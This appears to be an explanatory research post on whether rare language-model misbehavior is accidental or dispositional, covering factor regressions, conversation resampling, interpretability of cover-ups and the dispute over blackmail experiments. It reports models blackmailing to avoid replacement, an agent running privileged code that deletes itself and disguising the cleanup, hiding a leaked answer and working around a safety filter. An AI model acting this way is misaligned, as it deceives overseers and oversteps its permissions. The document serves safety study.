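| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| A goal stated in the model's instructions | Instructions to avoid misaligned behavior |
| A conflict between the model's goal and people's | Instructions to act alone or to consult people |
| A threat to replace or restrict the model | Instructions on how to reason |
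| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the misbehavior would work | Date of the scenario |
| Whether its reasoning is private | Label placed around its written reasoning |

They set the factors at random and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models made by four companies. Then they fitted a regression in which each factor multiplies the odds of misbehavior. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as a rise from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds.

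The strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the 12 factors explained, so the strategic and non-strategic groups mattered about equally. The strategic share is the average of how much the strategic factors improve the regression's predictions on their own and how much they add once the non-strategic factors are included. If those were 60% and 50% of the total improvement, the share would be 55%. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the share was between 30% and 70%, and it showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Järviniemi and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether half is high or low.

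Stating a goal or creating a conflict had the expected effect in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. This consistency across models and settings is what we would expect from a general tendency, since none of the factors would have mattered if the misbehavior were pure chance. But the tendency need not be strategic. Whether the misbehavior could succeed made little difference, which Järviniemi and colleagues count as some evidence that models respond more to the striking parts of a story than to consequences. They caution that their cues about success were subtler than their cues about goals and threats.

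Changing a model's incentives can also change what behavior is reasonable. The three Claude 4.5 models almost never held back the email about the chips unless their goal conflicted with the user's. When the goals conflicted, they often asked the user for clarification before sending it. This counted as unsanctioned behavior, but a careful human assistant might have done the same.

Changing the date or the label around the reasoning, as a check on superficial wording, had small effects. The label "scratchpad reasoning", which appears in many published safety tests, was one of the few with a detectable effect. It slightly changed the behavior of the most capable models, perhaps because they had learned to act differently in settings that resemble tests.

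The main confound is selection. The researchers typically saw no misbehavior in their first versions of the settings, so they adjusted the settings until some appeared. Suppose a researcher writes 100 versions of a scenario in which the model faces a threat, and runs each one 100 times. If the true rate of misbehavior is 1% in every version, the worst version will typically show misbehavior in about four runs by chance. If the researcher then removes the threat from that version and sees misbehavior in one of 100 runs, the threat will seem to have caused three quarters of the misbehavior, although it had no effect.

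To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues judged each adjustment by its effect over random combinations of the factors and on randomly chosen models. That protects the comparison between factors, but the settings are still unusual and were tuned by the researchers to produce misbehavior. The test also needs many runs when the misbehavior is rare. Comparing two rates near 1 in 10,000 takes hundreds of thousands of runs for each.

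A strategic model might keep its rate of misbehavior low on purpose, so that it misbehaves a few times in a large deployment but never in a small test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of whether models can do this. The prompt told the model to take a harmless action, such as naming a variable "foo", in 1% of runs, which should have produced about 40 cases in 4,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview never took the action unless the prompt supplied a random string or explained how to make one, and with that help they took it between 2 and 22 times. Without help, Mythos Preview usually reasoned that 1% is very unlikely, so it should not take the action. Rare misbehavior by these three models was therefore probably not the result of a deliberate policy.

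### Persistence within a conversation

If a false report came from a lasting state of the conversation, later replies should contain more false reports, but if it was an accident, the next reply should be as reliable as usual.

Suppose 0.1% of runs enter a bad mode in which the model misbehaves in half of its replies. In the other 99.9% of runs, it misbehaves once in 10,000 replies. The first reply in some run is a false report. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that this run is in the bad mode is

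(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.83

Seeing one misbehavior raises the probability of the bad mode from 0.1% to about 83%. Half of the replies in the bad mode misbehave, so the chance that the next reply also misbehaves is about 42%. Without modes, every reply would have the same average chance of misbehaving, 0.06%, about 700 times lower.

Every clean reply after the false one roughly halves the odds of the bad mode:

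| Clean replies after the false report | Probability of the bad mode |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 38% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.5% |

These figures depend on how common the bad mode is. If only one run in 100,000 entered it, a single false report would raise the probability that a run was in the bad mode to about 5%. A developer who doesn't know what share of runs enter the mode can estimate it from many runs by counting how often a second misbehavior follows a first.

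Language models continue whatever is already in the text, which confounds tests that count repeated misbehavior within one sample. After one false report, even one that began with a stray word, a second is more likely because a consistent story is more probable than a sudden correction.

Before Mythos Preview's release, outside testers measured this effect for a different misbehavior. They gave models transcripts of research work that already contained small actions undermining AI safety research, and counted how often the models continued undermining it. According to Anthropic, an early version of Mythos Preview did so in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the early version started from scratch, the testers never saw it undermine the research. A model can therefore continue a misbehavior that it rarely or never begins,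 so continuing it is only weak evidence of a tendency to begin it.

A model's only record of a run is the text, including any hidden reasoning. If a bad mode existed before the false report, it must have been present in the earlier text, perhaps in a phrase too subtle for a reader to notice. The developer can delete the false report and sample new replies from the point just before it. About half of them will misbehave if the run was already in the bad mode, compared with about one in 10,000 if the report was an accident. Twenty new replies are enough to tell the two apart, because a run in the bad mode has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving 20 clean replies.

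### Resampling from points in the reasoning

The same method works at every point in a run. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a developer can cut that reasoning after any sentence, generate the rest many times and see where the probability of misbehavior rises. This works well for rare behavior because the developer starts from a run that has already gone wrong. For a run of 20 sentences, generating 100 continuations from each sentence would take only 2,000 in total, or fewer if the developer starts from a later sentence.

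If the misbehavior is an accident, its rate should be ordinary until one stray step and high afterward, and removing the content of that step should remove the misbehavior. If the model has a tendency to misbehave, the content should return in other words. For example, a model that can't write "skip" would write "ignore" or "leave out", and its report would still omit the failing test.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this kind of return on a blackmail scenario that Anthropic researchers had published. In it, a model that faces replacement learns that a man named Kyle is having an affair and can threaten to expose him. From each of four reasoning models with published weights, they took 20 runs that had ended in blackmail and generated 100 new continuations from each sentence of the reasoning. They sorted the sentences into types, such as spotting leverage,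 making a plan and expressing self-preservation, and the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to accepting the replacement.

One resampling test measures a sentence's resilience, the number of times it must be resampled before its content stops reappearing later in the reasoning. For runs in which the content never reappears, the test also measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

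Statements of self-preservation, such as declaring that the model's survival comes before ethics, had the lowest resilience. They disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them changed the outcomes by a divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. With only two outcomes, a move from 50% to between 52% and 54% would produce a divergence of that size. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle about the affair, had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival was mostly a rationalization, and that blackmail followed from noticing the leverage and forming a plan.

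The result doesn't show that the threat of replacement was irrelevant, because Macar and colleagues resampled the reasoning without changing the prompt, which contained the threat. Järviniemi and colleagues found that conflicts and threats in the prompt made unsanctioned behavior more common overall. The two results are compatible if the threat affects the model's plans other than through its sentences about survival.

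Some influences are spread over many steps of reasoning. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they copied the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers from there. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. A tendency to hide failures could work the same way, through many slightly biased choices about what to check and what to mention, and a developer who looked only for one decisive sentence would then miss it.

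Resampling is confounded when the text is not something the model would have written. Researchers have often tested reasoning by inserting their own sentences. Macar and colleagues compared this method with inserting sentences the model generated at the same point. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no effect on the nearby reasoning 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the model's own. Handwritten edits can therefore make a step seem less important than it is.

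Anthropic resampled real coding sessions in which its models had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session just before the destructive action and had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 choose the next action. Fewer than half of the new actions were destructive, so the preceding text had not made the action inevitable. Mythos Preview behaved less destructively than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic warns that the size of the gap depended heavily on which model's sessions supplied the text.

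### Looking inside the model

The remaining test examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes from its weights as it processes each token. If a false report came from a tendency to conceal, activity related to concealment should appear before or during the false statement. If the report was an accident, we would expect no such activity until after the error, when the model is continuing a text that already contains a falsehood.

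Anthropic reports that during internal testing, in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, earlier versions of Mythos Preview took actions they appeared to recognize as forbidden and then tried to conceal them. Anthropic also monitored coding sessions and found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million, and none in the final version. Its researchers examined two of these sessions closely with two tools. One is a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activations into thousands of features, many of which become active on a recognizable subject. The other is an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words.

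In one session, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It found a way to insert code into a configuration file so that the code would run with extra privileges and then delete itself. A comment in the code gave a harmless reason for the deletion, that it would keep later file comparisons clean. But while the model ran the cleanup commands, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer described the step as a cleanup to avoid detection.

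The other session contains both an accident and something that looks like a tendency. The model had instructions not to read database records that held the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests a mistake. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. The model submitted the leaked number but widened the margin of error around it, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion were active as it did so.

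This is stronger evidence of a tendency than the text alone would be, but the verbalizer can invent details, so Anthropic relies on it only when the same idea keeps recurring. A feature may also respond to a subject rather than to an intention. In a third session, a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting and the model planned a workaround. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer's description suggested that the model treated the workaround as legitimate. A count of how often these features are active in sessions without any cover-up would also strengthen the evidence.

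A feature's effect on behavior can also depend on how strongly the feature is active. Anthropic's researchers took a session in which the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials, and artificially raised or lowered a feature for unsafe and risky code. Lowering it made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Raising it strongly also reduced the searching, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. The feature therefore influences the behavior, as the causal-basis position requires, but someone who saw it active in a log could not tell from that alone whether it was pushing the model toward the misbehavior or away from it.

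### Fine-tuned models that rarely misbehave

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, lets researchers check internal evidence because they know what they put into the model. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compares models' activations before and after such training and identifies several "misaligned persona" features, including one for a toxic persona. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, researchers found a direction in the activations of one misaligned model. Removing it from other models fine-tuned on different data also reduced their misbehavior, which points to a shared cause.

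In these models the misbehavior is fairly common. To study what happens when it is rare, a researcher ran a small exploratory experiment, fine-tuning Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights on medical advice. Dangerously bad advice made up 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the training data, and the rest was good. The researcher then measured how far each model's activations had moved from those of a model trained only on good advice.

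When 5% of the advice was bad, the activations moved 28% as far as they did when all of it was bad, and at 10% they moved 45% as far. Language models that graded answers to open-ended questions flagged a meaningful share of them only when all the advice was bad. On questions that an automated search had chosen to expose the problem, detection began when half the advice was bad.

So a model can change internally while its answers still look normal. But the distance between two sets of activations measures any change, including harmless ones. Other researchers found that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that reveal the subject of the training data even when the model processes random text. Part of the 28% may therefore reflect which advice the model was trained on, rather than a tendency to harm people. A better test would measure movement along a direction already shown to cause misbehavior,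 and check whether removing that direction lowers the misbehavior rate measured with importance sampling.

### The dispute over blackmail experiments

Researchers disagree about how much such evidence shows, and the blackmail scenario has become a common test case. Their arguments address different claims among the three distinguished earlier: that a model can produce an output, that it does so at a certain rate, and that a disposition explains it.

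Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee, became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but nobody had recorded how often she produced combinations that made no sense. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded all of another chimpanzee's sessions, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it.

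Summerfield and colleagues object to anecdotes because a striking transcript shows that a model can produce an output, but not how often or why. They also object to missing controls, mainly because without them it is hard to show a disposition. They point out that perfect behavior is the wrong baseline, since randomness in inputs and outputs will cause lapses without any bad intent. One study of chess, for instance, counted unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, although some may simply have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the study's conclusion for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. Their objection to mentalistic words such as "pretending" and "willing" is a separate issue, because a model could have a stable disposition to produce false reports without any belief or desire behind it.

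Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, defends the blackmail experiment as an existence proof. Anthropic trains its models not to do such things, so even one situation in which a model blackmails someone without being instructed to shows that the training failed. One blackmail email in a billion runs would not be enough, because every model without truncated sampling would fail that test, however it was trained. Hubinger's argument works because the scenario produces blackmail often enough to study, so it is a claim about the rate on one prompt as well as about what a model can do. The argument holds whether the cause is a drive to survive or a habit of playing villains.

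Järviniemi, the UK study's lead author, makes much the same distinction between showing that models still misbehave badly after the best available training and showing that they do so for the reasons that make some theorists expect alignment to be hard. One such reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals are easier to reach with more power and without being shut down. Järviniemi thinks the blackmail experiment supports the first finding and leaves the second open. Järviniemi and colleagues also accept searching for scenarios that provoke misbehavior as a way to demonstrate a failure, but say that it undermines conclusions about the nature of the misbehavior.

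That distinction seems right, because a model could have a stable disposition to blackmail that has nothing to do with survival. The resampling results suggest this, as does the finding that it mattered little whether misbehavior would succeed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the system card, traces blackmail by Claude models to patterns learned from their original training text that later training did not suppress enough. Anthropic does not expect such misbehavior to be consistent across situations or to serve a long-term plan. If that is correct, Hubinger's conclusion that training failed still holds, but the failure gives little support to the theory of instrumental convergence.

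The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objects that the blackmail scenario is too bizarre to have a clear equivalent in real life, and doubts that the behavior would be wrong in whatever real situation matched it. The first point concerns the rate, since a rate measured on one strange prompt is weak evidence of the rate over the prompts users send, though it can still be accurate for that prompt. The second concerns the rule for counting misbehavior, which all three claims depend on. Hubinger could reply that the output was a training failure simply because Anthropic, the developer, did not want it.

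The two cover-ups by Mythos Preview that Anthropic analyzed closely weren't contrived, because they happened in the company's internal coding sessions and not in a scenario that researchers had tuned until it produced misbehavior. But the two transcripts were chosen for being alarming, so they are still anecdotes of the kind that Summerfield and colleagues distrust, even with data on the model's activations. To meet both objections, a developer would need to resample those sessions from a point before the cover-up, reword them, and change what the model stood to gain.
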